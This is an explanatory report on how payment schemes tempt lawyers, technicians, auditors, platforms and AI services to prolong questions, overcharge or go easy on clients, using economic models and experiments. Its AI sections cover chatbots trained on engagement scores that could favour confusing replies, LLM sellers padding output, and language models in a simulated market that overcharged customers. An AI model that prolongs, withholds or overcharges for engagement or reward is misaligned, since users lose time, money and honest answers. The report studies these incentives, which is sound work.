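# Overseers and Intermediaries Whose Income Depends on Continued Disagreement

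## What does it mean to be paid for disagreement?

Lawyers, arbitrators, auditors and consultants are paid to help with questions that other people cannot settle alone. Some of them earn more when a dispute lasts, another one starts or the client comes back, and economists have long asked whether such pay gives experts a reason to leave questions open. The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers use people, outside firms and other AI systems to check what their models do, and users take advice from chat assistants whose operators may profit from users' attention.

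A computer technician who charges by the hour can earn more by billing extra time, even after the question of what is wrong has been answered. The economists Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested what technicians do in this position. They took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops, each with only a destroyed memory module, which normally takes no more than half an hour to fix. Some customers said they would pay for the repair themselves, and others said an insurer would pay. The University of Cologne (2016) reported in *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* that the shops that stated their hours billed an average of 33 minutes when the customer was paying and 61 minutes when an insurer was. The average price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it, and the extra minutes account for about 70 percent of the difference.

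The machine and its fault were the same in both groups; the only difference was who would pay for the repair. When the economists put five possible explanations to 15 repair shops, most chose the one that insured customers care less about costs because a third party pays. Nobody can tell from an invoice alone whether a technician worked slowly or overstated the hours. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of the field, classifies the result as mostly overstated working time, with some needless replacement of parts.

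### Credence goods

A repair of this kind is a credence good, a service whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973. The car owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (too little work to solve the problem), overtreatment (more work than the problem needs) and overcharging (a bill for work that nobody did). Which of these tempts the expert depends on what the buyer can check. Suppose a customer pays only if the car runs, but cannot observe the repair. A dishonest garage owner will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, since doing the expensive one would only add to his costs. If the customer asks for the old part back, the owner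 can no longer bill for a replacement he didn't make, but he may replace a part that was still good.

Both temptations have counterparts in the sale of AI text. Many companies charge for a language model's output by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this pricing gives the seller a reason to overcharge by misreporting the number of tokens, and that users cannot prove the misreporting or even know of it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined something closer to overtreatment, where the seller counts honestly but secretly makes the model write more than it otherwise would. An audit of 15 commercial services flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with this. A flag does not establish a motive, and the paper's definition includes any undisclosed lengthening, even one that the seller regards as an improvement.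 Whatever the seller's motive, the buyer can read every word of the answer and still not know how long it would have been without the interference.

Advice and judgment are credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot easily tell how much they need, even after buying. This is especially hard to fix because a client who knew how many hours a legal question required would need the lawyer less.

### Who checks, who pays

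In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. The share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The developer or research group pays for the debates. Human judges may earn a wage. In the experiment described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), they earned the same hourly rate however well they judged. An AI debater earns no money, though training can reward it for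 persuading the judge.

Red-teaming is paid or volunteer testing that looks for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model. The developer usually commissions it and pays a fee for the engagement or a bounty for each flaw found. Specialised organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether a model's safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessments of AI are almost always done under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so the public rarely learns the terms.

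An evaluation vendor is an outside organisation that measures a model's abilities, risks or safeguards, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies together fund this work. Vendors also depend on developers for access to models, because developers take part voluntarily and can withhold their next model from an assessor they dislike. Brundage and colleagues think this puts implicit pressure on vendors to soften critical conclusions. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the pressure first-hand but also have an interest in the larger market for audits that they propose.

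Chat assistants advise the user directly. The operator may earn its income from subscriptions, advertising or usage fees, so that income depends on whether the user stays, gives the service attention or generates more text. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) groups digital platforms with management consulting and legal advice as cases where an expert gains from a long engagement and the user wants the answer soon.

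### Forms of payment

The size of a fee matters less here than the event that triggers it. The table sets out the main forms.

| Form of payment | What brings in money | Typical case | Interest it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per round | More time or more exchanges on one question | Hourly fee; charge per token | Length |
| Pay per case | Each dispute handled, however long it takes | Fixed fee per arbitration | Volume and quick closure |
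| Pay per finding | Each fault reported | Bug bounty; share of recovered money | More reports, weak ones included |
| Pay by engagement | Attention, messages, return visits | Chat app that lives on advertising | A user who keeps talking and comes back |
| Client-paid review | A contract from the party under review | Credit rating that the borrower buys | Conclusions the client likes |
| Flat salary | Holding the post | Salaried inspector | None in length or number; little reward for effort |

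Real contracts mix these forms. A taxi fare combines a fixed charge with a charge for distance, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part gives the driver a reason to serve many passengers and so to avoid detours. Client-paid review can accompany any of the other forms, since it concerns who chooses and pays the reviewer. For example, an auditor who bills a client by the hour has an incentive to prolong the audit and to reach a conclusion the client likes.

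Paying experts a fixed fee per case will often prevent delay, but it also rewards an expert who finishes each visit promptly without solving the problem, if the customer then has to return. In the market that *Doing Less for More* (2025) models, an unsolved problem can bring the first expert more business later because returning is easier for the customer than searching for someone new.

People on a flat salary earn nothing extra for working another hour or reporting another finding, but their employer still has its own interests. A salaried tester at an evaluation vendor, for example, works for an organisation that wants access to the next model.

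### Four distortions

Prolonging means delaying an answer that could have come sooner. A taxi driver who knowingly takes an indirect route is prolonging the ride. In one study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour. Eleven percent asked for more than the fare for the distance they had driven, which is overcharging and requires no delay.

Over-finding means reporting unfounded faults because reports bring in money. In a Swiss experiment from the same review, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. Dentists earn their money from treatment, but they need a diagnosis to sell it. The reviewers count all 50 recommendations as fraud, although a few may have been honest mistakes.

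An overseer is lenient when it settles a question in favour of the party that pays it. For example, Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing had become "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. They see the same danger for AI wherever auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, and note that the bias toward the client can be unconscious.

Premature closure means ending a dispute before the evidence justifies it. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop a debate, then examined the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 33 percent of these, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after a change of mind, before the debaters could reply. The judges' hourly wage gave them no reason to hurry, but their score did, because it fell slightly with each extra round. Overconfidence could have led to the same early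 stops, however.

The four problems push in different directions, though people tend to group them all under "conflict of interest", which hides the difference. Prolonging and premature closure affect when a question is closed, while over-finding and leniency affect the answer. A payment rule that reduces one problem can therefore increase its opposite. If a client replaces an hourly fee with a fixed one to prevent delay, the expert gains from finishing before the work is done. A bounty gives a tester a reason to look harder than a lenient reviewer would, but also a reason to submit doubtful reports.

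### Income and training reward

A person or a firm can want money and act to get it. A model earns nothing, but it does undergo training. In one common kind, a procedure gives the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward rises with the length of a conversation or with return visits, training will favour whatever produces them, even if neither the model nor its makers intends any particular way of producing them.

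Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built such a score for Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They labeled the chatbots' replies based on users' behavior. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. They then trained a second model on a large set of labeled conversations to predict the label. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, four in one series of tests, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and user retention rose by more than 30 percent.

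The company openly sought engagement, and the long conversations were intended. But the label did not distinguish between a reply that delighted the user and one that left the user confused enough to ask again, so the filter could let confusing replies through even if nobody at the company wanted confused users. The trials don't show whether this happened, because they concerned casual talk and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's question went unanswered. The results establish that a score can select for length, but it is an inference that a score can also select for withheld answers.

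Income and reward can also favor different behavior. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were paid for their time, so they earned more when a debate ran longer, but they lost 0.05 points of their score for each additional round. Conversely, a model may be rewarded for length even when its company's income does not depend on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions that AI judges are prone to verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, so a company that uses them to score its model's answers may train the model to be long-winded. Knowing how a company makes money is therefore not enough to know what its model has learned to do.

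### Useful and prolonged disagreement

Disagreement is often worth paying for. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84 percent of the time when they heard two opposed debaters, and 74 percent of the time when they heard one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. The debates were also 32 percent shorter than the one-sided sessions. An opponent who points out the flaw in an argument can save the judge many questions.

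Elasky and colleagues tested which part of a debate helps the judge. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts with three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. Removing the rounds in which the two sides answered each other did not measurably change the quality of the verdicts, so most of the benefit had come from one independent critique. Carro and colleagues saw something similar among people. In groups that had read a debate, 63.0 percent of the judges had the right answer before they discussed it among themselves, and 62.2 percent had it after several minutes of discussion.

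Later rounds can still be useful. The judge in the programming and logic tests could see the problem and the proposed solution from the start. But the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could not read the story they had to answer questions about, and each round let the debaters quote a little more of it, so stopping early could deprive the judges of new evidence. An exchange is useful while it can still give a well-informed judge good reason to change their mind. After that it only prolongs the disagreement, and a payer cannot tell from the number of rounds alone when that point has been reached.

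Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of one AI model, gave some copies true background beliefs about the topic and others false ones, and required each panel to reach a consensus after reading a debate. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

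## When does a payee gain by leaving a question open?

An expert often knows before the client does that another round will add nothing. A lawyer, for example, may see from the first documents how a case will end. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies secrets of this kind, in which the hidden fact is when something happened. In one example, a manager keeps quiet about a subordinate's new skill because headquarters would otherwise move the worker to another role. Such silence benefits the person keeping the secret only under certain conditions, which a small model helps to find.

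### A model of stalling

The model is an illustration devised for this report. An expert already knows the answer to a client's question and decides in each round whether to reveal it. Revealing it ends the fees and earns W, any bonus for settling the question plus the value of future business. Stalling earns the fee f for the round, minus c, the cost of pretending to work. The client detects the stalling with probability d, in which case the client ends the engagement and withholds W. Otherwise the expert faces the same choice in the next round. The expert values money received a round later at δ times its value today, where δ is slightly below 1.

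Let V be the value of stalling until the client notices. It consists of this round's net fee plus, if the client has not noticed, the same value again one round later:

V = (f − c) + (1 − d)δV

Solving for V gives:

V = (f − c) / (1 − (1 − d)δ)

The expert reveals the answer at once only if W is at least V. Stalling for one round and then revealing yields (f − c) + (1 − d)δW, which exceeds W exactly when W is below V, so the threshold is the same. Because the expert faces the same choice in every round, an expert who gains by stalling once also gains by stalling again.

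Suppose a round brings in 100 and costs 20 to fake, the client has a 10 percent chance of noticing, and δ is 0.95. The threshold is then 80 / 0.145, about 552. If the chance of detection rises to 30 percent, the threshold drops to about 239. An expert who stands to earn 400 from future business would stall with the first client but be prompt with the more watchful one.

The less watchful client could make up the difference with a settlement bonus of about 152. But such bonuses can cost more than they save. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen 2022) studies a firm that takes advice on a project from an expert who would like to prolong his employment. The Becker Friedman Institute describes a consulting example of Madsen's in which the firm pays a completion bonus so large that the consultant no longer cares whether the project ends. The consultant then reports truthfully when there is nothing left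 to improve, but the firm loses $2.2 million in present value, whereas an at-will arrangement would have earned it $1.5 million.

### Caps on the number of rounds

A client can also limit how long the expert may take. Suppose the contract allows three paid rounds, after which the expert must answer and still collects the 400. Stalling once and then answering is worth 80 + 0.855 × 400, or 422. Using all three rounds is worth about 457. Both are better than the 400 for answering immediately, so the expert still has no reason to answer early and stalls right up to the cap. The cap does help the client, because it cuts the expected bill for stalling from 1,000 to 271.

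Withholding W from an expert who reaches the cap without answering would change little, because the expert would stall until the last permitted round and then answer. A bonus that shrinks every round works better. With the three-round cap, the client needs to offer about 57 for an answer in the first round, 41 in the second and 22 in the third. Without the cap, the bonus would have to stay at 152 for as long as the question was open.

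Madsen derives a contract with a deadline and incentive payments that decline as the deadline approaches. Curello and Sinander find that good schemes keep a person who is hiding information indifferent, at every moment, between revealing it now and revealing it later. They apply this to unemployment insurance, where the worker may be hiding a job offer. Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one afterwards, and Curello and Sinander show when such a scheme is close to optimal.

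A deadline does more harm when the expert is still looking for the answer. *Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs*, a paper on strategic delay, considers a manager who benefits for as long as a project runs. A strict deadline gives the manager less reason to put off the work, but also makes the project less likely to be finished in time. If the client then acts on whatever answer is available, the deadline has replaced delay with a premature decision.

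Falling bonuses can also be wrong for an expert who is still searching. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li 2026) models a firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug. The scientist may privately see a promising result long before the drug succeeds. If the firm knew of that result, it could offer a smaller bonus for success, so the scientist has a reason to hide it. Li's solution is to set the bonus for each date in advance, regardless of what the scientist reports. The bonuses rise during the research stage, then drop to a low, constant level. But if the scientist can hide success itself, rising bonuses may reward waiting, and Li shows that under certain conditions the best schedule never rises. The expert in the stalling model can likewise hide a finished answer.

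### Other work in the queue

So far the expert has had no other work after answering. Suppose instead that other cases are waiting, and that a round spent on one of them earns a after costs. Stalling now means giving up a, so the threshold becomes (f − c − a) / (1 − (1 − d)δ). If the waiting cases pay equally well, a is 80 and the threshold is zero. The expert then gains nothing by stalling, because the next case would earn the same 80 without risking W. If they pay half as much, a is 40 and the threshold is about 276. If they pay more, the expert has a reason to drop the present case too soon.

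Equal pay here means equal pay after subtracting the cost of effort. If a new client also pays 100 a round but requires real work that costs the expert 50, stalling still earns the expert 30 more per round, and the threshold is about 207 even when new clients are waiting.

*Queuing for Expert Services* (Debo, Toktay and Van Wassenhove, 2008) reaches a related result for an expert whose customers arrive at random and cannot judge how much service they need. The expert gives slower service to customers who arrive when there is no one else to serve.

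In the Swiss field experiment with a patient who needed no dental treatment, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) recorded how long the patient would have had to wait for the next appointment at each practice. Each additional day of waiting was associated with a fall of more than one percentage point in the likelihood of an unnecessary recommendation. The number of dentists in the area and the practice's price level made no significant difference. *Health Services as Credence Goods* attributes the pattern to unused capacity. Waiting times were not assigned at random, though, and honest dentists may have longer waits because they attract more patients. The dentists were also selling extra fillings rather than extra time, so the result supports the claim about idle capacity but is only weak evidence about delay.

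### Three payees

An expert can gain by leaving a question open if pay rises while it stays open, the expert has some influence over when it is settled, stalling looks like real difficulty, and no other available work pays as well. All four conditions must hold, and W must also be below the threshold.

| Condition | Hourly lawyer | Judge paid per case, with a backlog | Salaried inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
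| Pay rises while the question stays open | Yes | No | No, unless the job ends with the inquiry |
| The payee influences when it ends | Partly; the client may settle | Yes | Usually |
| Stalling looks like real difficulty | Often | Often | Often |
| No work that pays as well is waiting | Only in slack periods | No; the next case brings a new fee | Yes; other files bring no extra pay |
| Likely interest | Prolonging, when short of work | Quick closure | Neither, as far as pay goes |

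All three payees can usually blame a deliberate delay on the difficulty of the work. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, models a startup that wants its investor to keep paying and controls what the investor hears about progress. When the project is promising enough, the startup reports only its completion, and reports it late. It can justify the delay by saying it needs to re-check the data first. The investor might send a monitor to the laboratory, but suitable experts may be scarce, and the startup can object that a visit would risk a leak.

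A long case is also poor evidence that the expert is stalling. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues show that overruns and cancellations occur even when a sponsor manages a project as well as possible. A client who treated every overrun as stalling would punish honest experts who have hard cases.

Whether an hourly lawyer gains by leaving a case open depends largely on who controls it. Bebchuk and Guzman (1996), in *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, examine settlement talks in which the client decides whether to settle. A plaintiff expects to win $1,000 at trial. Her lawyer has already worked 50 hours at $1 an hour, and a trial would take 250 more. If she pays by the hour, a trial is worth only $750 to her, so a defendant who makes a single final offer can settle for that amount. If the lawyer works for a percentage of the award, a trial costs her nothing extra, and the defendant has to offer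 $1,000. Competition among lawyers sets the percentage so that the lawyer expects $50 either way. After paying the lawyer, the plaintiff keeps $700 under the hourly fee and $950 under the percentage fee. If each side were equally likely to make the final offer, the percentage fee would leave her $125 better off instead of $250.

Neither version of the example ends in a trial. The prospect of more hourly bills is enough to make the client settle for less, so an hourly fee that may tempt the lawyer to continue also gives the client a reason to stop early. The lawyers in Bebchuk and Guzman's example are not tempted, because their hourly fee only just covers what they could earn elsewhere, as with the expert who has a full queue. Bebchuk and Guzman also warn that the effect they describe is less likely to outweigh the conflict of interest between lawyer and client when the lawyer controls the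 case.

A lawyer paid a percentage fee would rather settle for a low amount than work another 250 hours at trial for the same share. The lawyer might even pay the client to accept a low offer. Bebchuk and Guzman assume that concern for reputation prevents this. Without that assumption, the settlement in their example would fall back to $750.

Holding another hearing delays the next fee for a judge with a backlog, so the judge has reason to decide quickly. Without a backlog, the judge would still gain nothing from stalling.

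For the salaried inspector, f is zero as long as the post is secure, so faking work would take effort and earn nothing. The inspector may still put off a difficult decision because deciding is unpleasant, but has no financial reason to. An inspector whose post ends when the inquiry issues its report, however, earns another month's salary for each month of delay, so in the model that inspector counts as paid per round.

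### Reputation

The model allows for the argument, often made by economists, that experts will not risk their reputations for a few extra fees. Future business is part of W, and a large enough W makes every expert resolve the question promptly. But an expert who stalls risks W only to the extent that the client can detect it, and buyers of credence goods are badly placed to do so. If the chance of detection in each round is 2 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 552 to about 1,159. If the client can never detect stalling, the threshold is 1,600, or twenty rounds' net fees.

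Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the effect of reputation in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether each buyer needed high or low quality, but buyers did not. When sellers could supply either quality and charge either price, they supplied low quality and charged for high in 88 percent of the cases where low quality was enough and such overcharging was possible. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, this figure fell to 62 percent and trade increased. But sellers still supplied low quality to buyers who needed high quality, in 53 percent of cases when buyers could not recognise them and 56 percent when they could.

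A rule that obliged sellers to solve the buyer's problem had a much larger effect, raising the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved from 18 to 84 percent. But buyers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them. Public reviews might have had a stronger effect, at least on faults that buyers can notice.

Some field evidence suggests that concern for reputation discourages overcharging. Rasch and Waibel used checks on garages by Germany's automobile association and found that a low concern for reputation increased the incentive to overcharge. This fits the model, in which an expert with little future business has little to lose. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* makes the same point about the growing number of small companies that sell access to language models.

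Concern for reputation can also do damage. A lawyer who wants to be known for speed, for instance, might settle a case that deserved another month, and clients would see the speed more easily than the loss. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which an expert's wish to look good now destroys all the gains from the relationship, but also shows that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives.

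### Stalling without intent

Many professionals do not stall. In the market that Dulleck and colleagues set up, 27 percent of sellers supplied the appropriate quality in all 16 rounds, although they could have cheated without penalty and buyers could not recognise them afterwards. The stalling model can show when delay is profitable, but not how many people will delay.

Delay can spread without anyone choosing it, because firms with slower habits may earn more. Suppose two consulting firms charge 100 a round. One answers a typical question in five rounds and earns 500. At the other, a partner reviews every draft twice, so the firm takes six rounds and earns 600. Its clients cannot tell whether the second review is worth having. If both firms have idle staff, the slower one has more money to hire and train people, who take its habits with them when they leave. Its partners may sincerely believe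 in the second review, much as an auditor can favour a client without noticing.

This kind of selection depends on the same conditions as deliberate stalling. If both firms had more clients than they could serve, each would earn 100 a round and the slower one would have no advantage. Clients who compared total bills might also move to the faster firm. And the second review may be useful, in which case the slower firm deserves its extra income. It is plausible that honest delay can be profitable, but this is an inference from how the payments work. Rasch and Waibel also found that garages in a critical financial situation had a greater incentive to overcharge. This shows that the pressure to survive can matter, but a struggling owner who overcharges may be doing so deliberately.

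Simulations with AI experts give a clearer example of overcharging without greed. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played the sellers in a credence goods market. Under one set of rules, they had to solve the customer's problem but could choose the price. They always overcharged customers with small problems unless they were instructed to dislike unequal outcomes. Sellers instructed to care about the total gains of both sides also overcharged, since a higher price moves money from the customer to the seller without changing the total.

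## How does a party paid for attention release what it knows?

In each round, the expert in the stalling model could give only the whole answer or none of it. A news feed or a consultant can also release part of the answer, or offer a small chance of hearing all of it. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) work out which policy earns the most for a platform whose income depends on attention when the user can leave at any moment.

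The user in the model must choose an action without knowing which is best. Each unit of time lowers her payoff by the same amount, and she can take in information only at a limited rate. She is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs by the laws of probability. She also knows what kind of information the platform supplies, so it cannot mislead her on average.

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the platform earns in proportion to the user's attention, which they measure by the amount of information she processes. Her eventual choice does not affect its earnings. The platform knows her preferences and starting beliefs perfectly and can send any kind of signal, which real platforms could do only with unlimited data and computing power. Hébert and Zhong also assume that reaching complete certainty would take so long that the user would rather learn nothing.

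### The two-signal example

In their worked example, the world is in state L or R with equal odds, and the user has to guess which. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so a blind guess has an expected value of 0. She also loses 2 for each unit of time she waits. The platform shows her mostly irrelevant content until, at a random time, a useful message arrives that points to L or R. The message is right with probability p and arrives at rate α, so the average wait is 1/α. Because the rate is the same in both states, she still considers them equally likely however long she waits without a message.

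Her limited capacity links the two numbers:

α × [H(½) − H(p)] ≤ 1, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(½) is about 0.693. A more reliable message removes more uncertainty, so it has to come less often. If the platform uses her full capacity, the average wait is 0.693 − H(p), and the offer is worth

V(p) = (2p − 1) − 2 × [0.693 − H(p)]

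The first term is her expected gain from following the message, and the second is her loss from waiting for it. V is highest where ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1, which gives p = e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent. The table compares this message with slower ones.

| Message | How often it is right | Average wait | Gain from acting on it | Cost of the wait | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's favourite | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
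| A slower one | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The slowest she will accept | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Certainty | 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

Hébert and Zhong work out the first two rows, and the same formula gives the others. The second message brings the platform more than three times as much attention as the first. The user accepts it because 0.02 is better than nothing. She has no reason to give up halfway, because her position does not change while she waits. The platform can slow the message a little more, until she no longer cares whether she stays. It cannot go as far as certainty, because she would leave at once.

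The platform therefore gains from delaying information but not from withholding it permanently, because a user would immediately leave a feed that never delivered anything useful, and the platform would earn nothing. The user who waits for the slow message leaves better informed than she would have chosen to be. Her chance of being right rises from 73.1 to 92.4 percent, which increases her expected gain by 0.39, but she loses time worth 0.63 to her. Someone who judged the platform only by how often its users are right would prefer the slow policy, even though it serves users worse.

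In this example the extra time at least brings extra knowledge. Hébert and Zhong also consider a user who can absorb any amount at once and a platform that earns only from the time she spends. She would like the whole truth immediately, but the platform delays it without teaching her anything more in the meantime. It reveals the truth at a random moment and sets the average wait so that her loss from waiting exactly equals the value of the truth to her. With the payoffs above, the average wait is half a unit of time.

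### Confident users and rare answers

Hébert and Zhong extend the result to any finite number of states and actions. In general, the user ends up no better off than if she had chosen with no information. Being free to leave does not help her, because the platform always offers just enough to keep her. They attribute this loss to the user giving the platform attention instead of money. If she could pay money for a stream of information, the platform would supply the one she likes best and charge for it, up to 0.24 in the example.

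The user also ends with more extreme beliefs. The platform gives her what she would have chosen if she valued her time less; in the example, the slowest acceptable message is the one she would pick for herself if she valued a unit of time at about 0.80 instead of 2. "Extreme" here means confident, and the confidence is justified, because when she is 92 percent sure, she is right 92 percent of the time. Hébert and Zhong compare the effect to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms lead people into, but people in real rabbit holes may be overconfident, which users in this model cannot be on average.

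Two kinds of signal produce these beliefs. A decisive signal is so informative that the user acts on it at once. A suspensive signal leaves her no more certain than she was at the start, so she stays. A user who begins at 50 percent cannot become less certain, so her belief does not move until the decisive signal comes. One who begins at 40 percent may jump to 60 and back several times before then.

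In the 2022 version, her belief could also rest at 50 percent along the way. A platform that can change its plans would not leave it there, because she values further information more at 50 percent than she did at the start. The platform could slow the information down and take the difference, and she would foresee this. Hébert and Zhong (2026) therefore conclude in the later version that, unless the platform can bind itself, her belief has to stay exactly as uncertain as it was when she arrived, at 40 or 60 percent. The platform earns just as much under this restriction. It never promised her more than the minimum, so it has no more generous promise to break.

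The platform in the basic model does not know the truth when it designs its signals, whereas the expert in the stalling model already has the answer. Hébert and Zhong argue, without a full formal treatment, that this difference does not matter, because a platform that knew the answer and gave any hint of it outside its usual signals would only make the user leave sooner.

The platform's best policy depends on what kind of attention earns money. If all attention does, the best policy in the 2026 version is "narrow but deep", meaning the platform stays on the user's question and tells her more about it than she wanted. If only attention to irrelevant material earns money, as when an advertiser pays for clicks, the best policy is "broad but noisy", with just enough useful content among the sponsored items to keep her there. In a classroom example from the 2022 version, a teacher who cares only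 about material outside the test gives a student focused on the test exactly the test preparation the student would have chosen for herself, plus as much other material as she will sit through.

### Patience and prior beliefs

Saeedi and colleagues model an expert and a client who may differ in how much they discount the future. The model covers consultants and lawyers as well as digital platforms. If the two start with the same beliefs, the expert releases the answer gradually when the client is less patient, but holds everything back and then releases it all at once when the expert is less patient.

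Suppose an answer known to be correct is worth 100 to a client now and loses half its value every hour, while acting on a guess now is worth 50. She will wait up to one hour for an answer that arrives at a known time. If the answer instead has the same chance of arriving in each minute she waits, she will accept an average wait of up to about 1.44 hours. She tolerates the longer average because, when value halves every hour, an early answer gains her more than an equally late one loses.

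An expert who does not mind when the money comes prefers an average of 1.44 hours of fees to a guaranteed hour, and so spreads the release over time. But the higher average depends on a few very long engagements, and the fees that arrive late in them are worth little to an expert who is more impatient than the client. Such an expert does better with the guaranteed hour and a full answer at the end. If the expert and the client discount at the same rate, the expert does equally well under either scheme.

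When the expert and the client start with different beliefs, the expert has another way to lengthen the engagement. Saeedi and colleagues find that the expert often begins by offering news that fits what the client already believes. One reason is that the two then disagree about how long the work will take. Suppose a client is 80 percent sure that her claim is good, while her lawyer thinks the odds are even. The lawyer first looks for evidence that will turn up only if the claim is good. The client thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such evidence exists, so the search seems worth paying for. The lawyer puts the chance at 50 percent and so expects to bill for longer. As the search goes on without result, the client's confidence falls, and the lawyer has to offer something else to keep her.

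The lawyer in this story tells no lies. Any confirmation the lawyer finds is true, and only the order of the work serves the lawyer's income. A client would find it hard to object to that order, since most people would look for supporting evidence first anyway.

### Selling knowledge in instalments

Experts may also release knowledge slowly when they earn nothing from attention. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) consider a firm that is deciding whether to hire an agent for a project but does not know if she is competent. A competent agent can prove her ability, but once the firm has seen the proof, it no longer needs to pay for it. In a 2010 draft, they say any seller of information faces the same difficulty, because buyers hesitate to pay for information of unknown value and the seller cannot show its value without giving it away.

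In their solution, the agent does best under some conditions to give away part of the information at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs". A buyer who refuses to pay for one piece loses the later ones, so neither side has much at stake at any one time. The agent still gets only part of what her information is worth, but a third party who mediates the sale allows her to get the maximum.

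Slow release is weak evidence of stalling, because a consultant who holds a free first meeting and then delivers a report in paid stages may fear that the client will take a complete report without paying. The payment terms help distinguish the two motives. An expert who fears not being paid has no reason to go slowly once someone both sides trust is holding the whole fee, but an expert who bills by the hour still earns more by taking longer.

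### Competition for the same user

A user with a slow adviser might go to another one. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle 2020) describes an equilibrium in which competing senders, such as websites or departments that want a chief executive's attention, pass on all their information in the shortest possible time. The 2024 version begins with a single sender for comparison. Each visit takes a fixed amount of the user's attention, and the sender gives each visit a small chance of revealing everything. If the information is worth ten visits to her, the chance is one in ten and she expects to make ten visits. As in Hébert and Zhong's model, the sender takes the whole benefit.

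When senders compete, each can take only as much attention as its information is worth beyond what the others supply. Suppose a user has to estimate a number and her loss is the square of her error. Her expected loss is 1 before she learns anything and 0.25 once she has all the available information. A lone sender makes her spend 0.75 in attention, the entire improvement. Now suppose two senders each hold half the information, with independent errors. Either half alone would bring her loss down to 0.40, so the other half adds only 0.15. By Knoepfle's formula, each sender can take 0.15, so she spends 0.30 in total and keeps 0.45 of the improvement. If the two merge, she again spends 0.75. If instead each sender had all the information, a single visit would be enough.

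The result depends on the senders' information being substitutes, meaning that each part is worth less to the user once she has the others. Knoepfle gives an example where this fails. Two senders have each tossed a coin, and the user has to guess whether the coins match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help her guess. Once she has seen the first, the second sender can demand as much attention as the full answer is worth to her. She foresees this and gives the first sender no attention, so she learns nothing. A second opinion on the same question should therefore speed up an adviser more than a second specialist whose work is useful only in combination with the first's.

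Even with substitutes, the fast outcome is the best equilibrium for the user, but there may be others. In the model, the user also sees exactly what each sender offers before she chooses. Buyers of credence goods often cannot tell which of two advisers would settle the matter sooner, so competition puts less pressure on either adviser.

### When the user keeps part of the gain

These results describe the most profitable policy, but they don't establish whether any platform or chat assistant follows it. The policy also changes under weaker assumptions. Suppose the platform in the two-signal example can identify the right answer at most 85 percent of the time. The user's confidence then cannot rise above 85 percent, and by the same formula she keeps about 0.16 of value. She keeps it only because the platform earns from the information she processes. If the platform earned from her time, it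 could send the same message more slowly and take the 0.16 as well.

Hébert and Zhong show that the platform's profit depends on sudden jumps in belief. If beliefs can move only smoothly and there are just two states, the platform can do no better than the policy the user would choose herself. In the example, she stops as soon as she is 73 percent sure, and without a jump the platform cannot move her past that point. With more than two states, the platform can do somewhat better because it can add information about matters that do not affect her decision.

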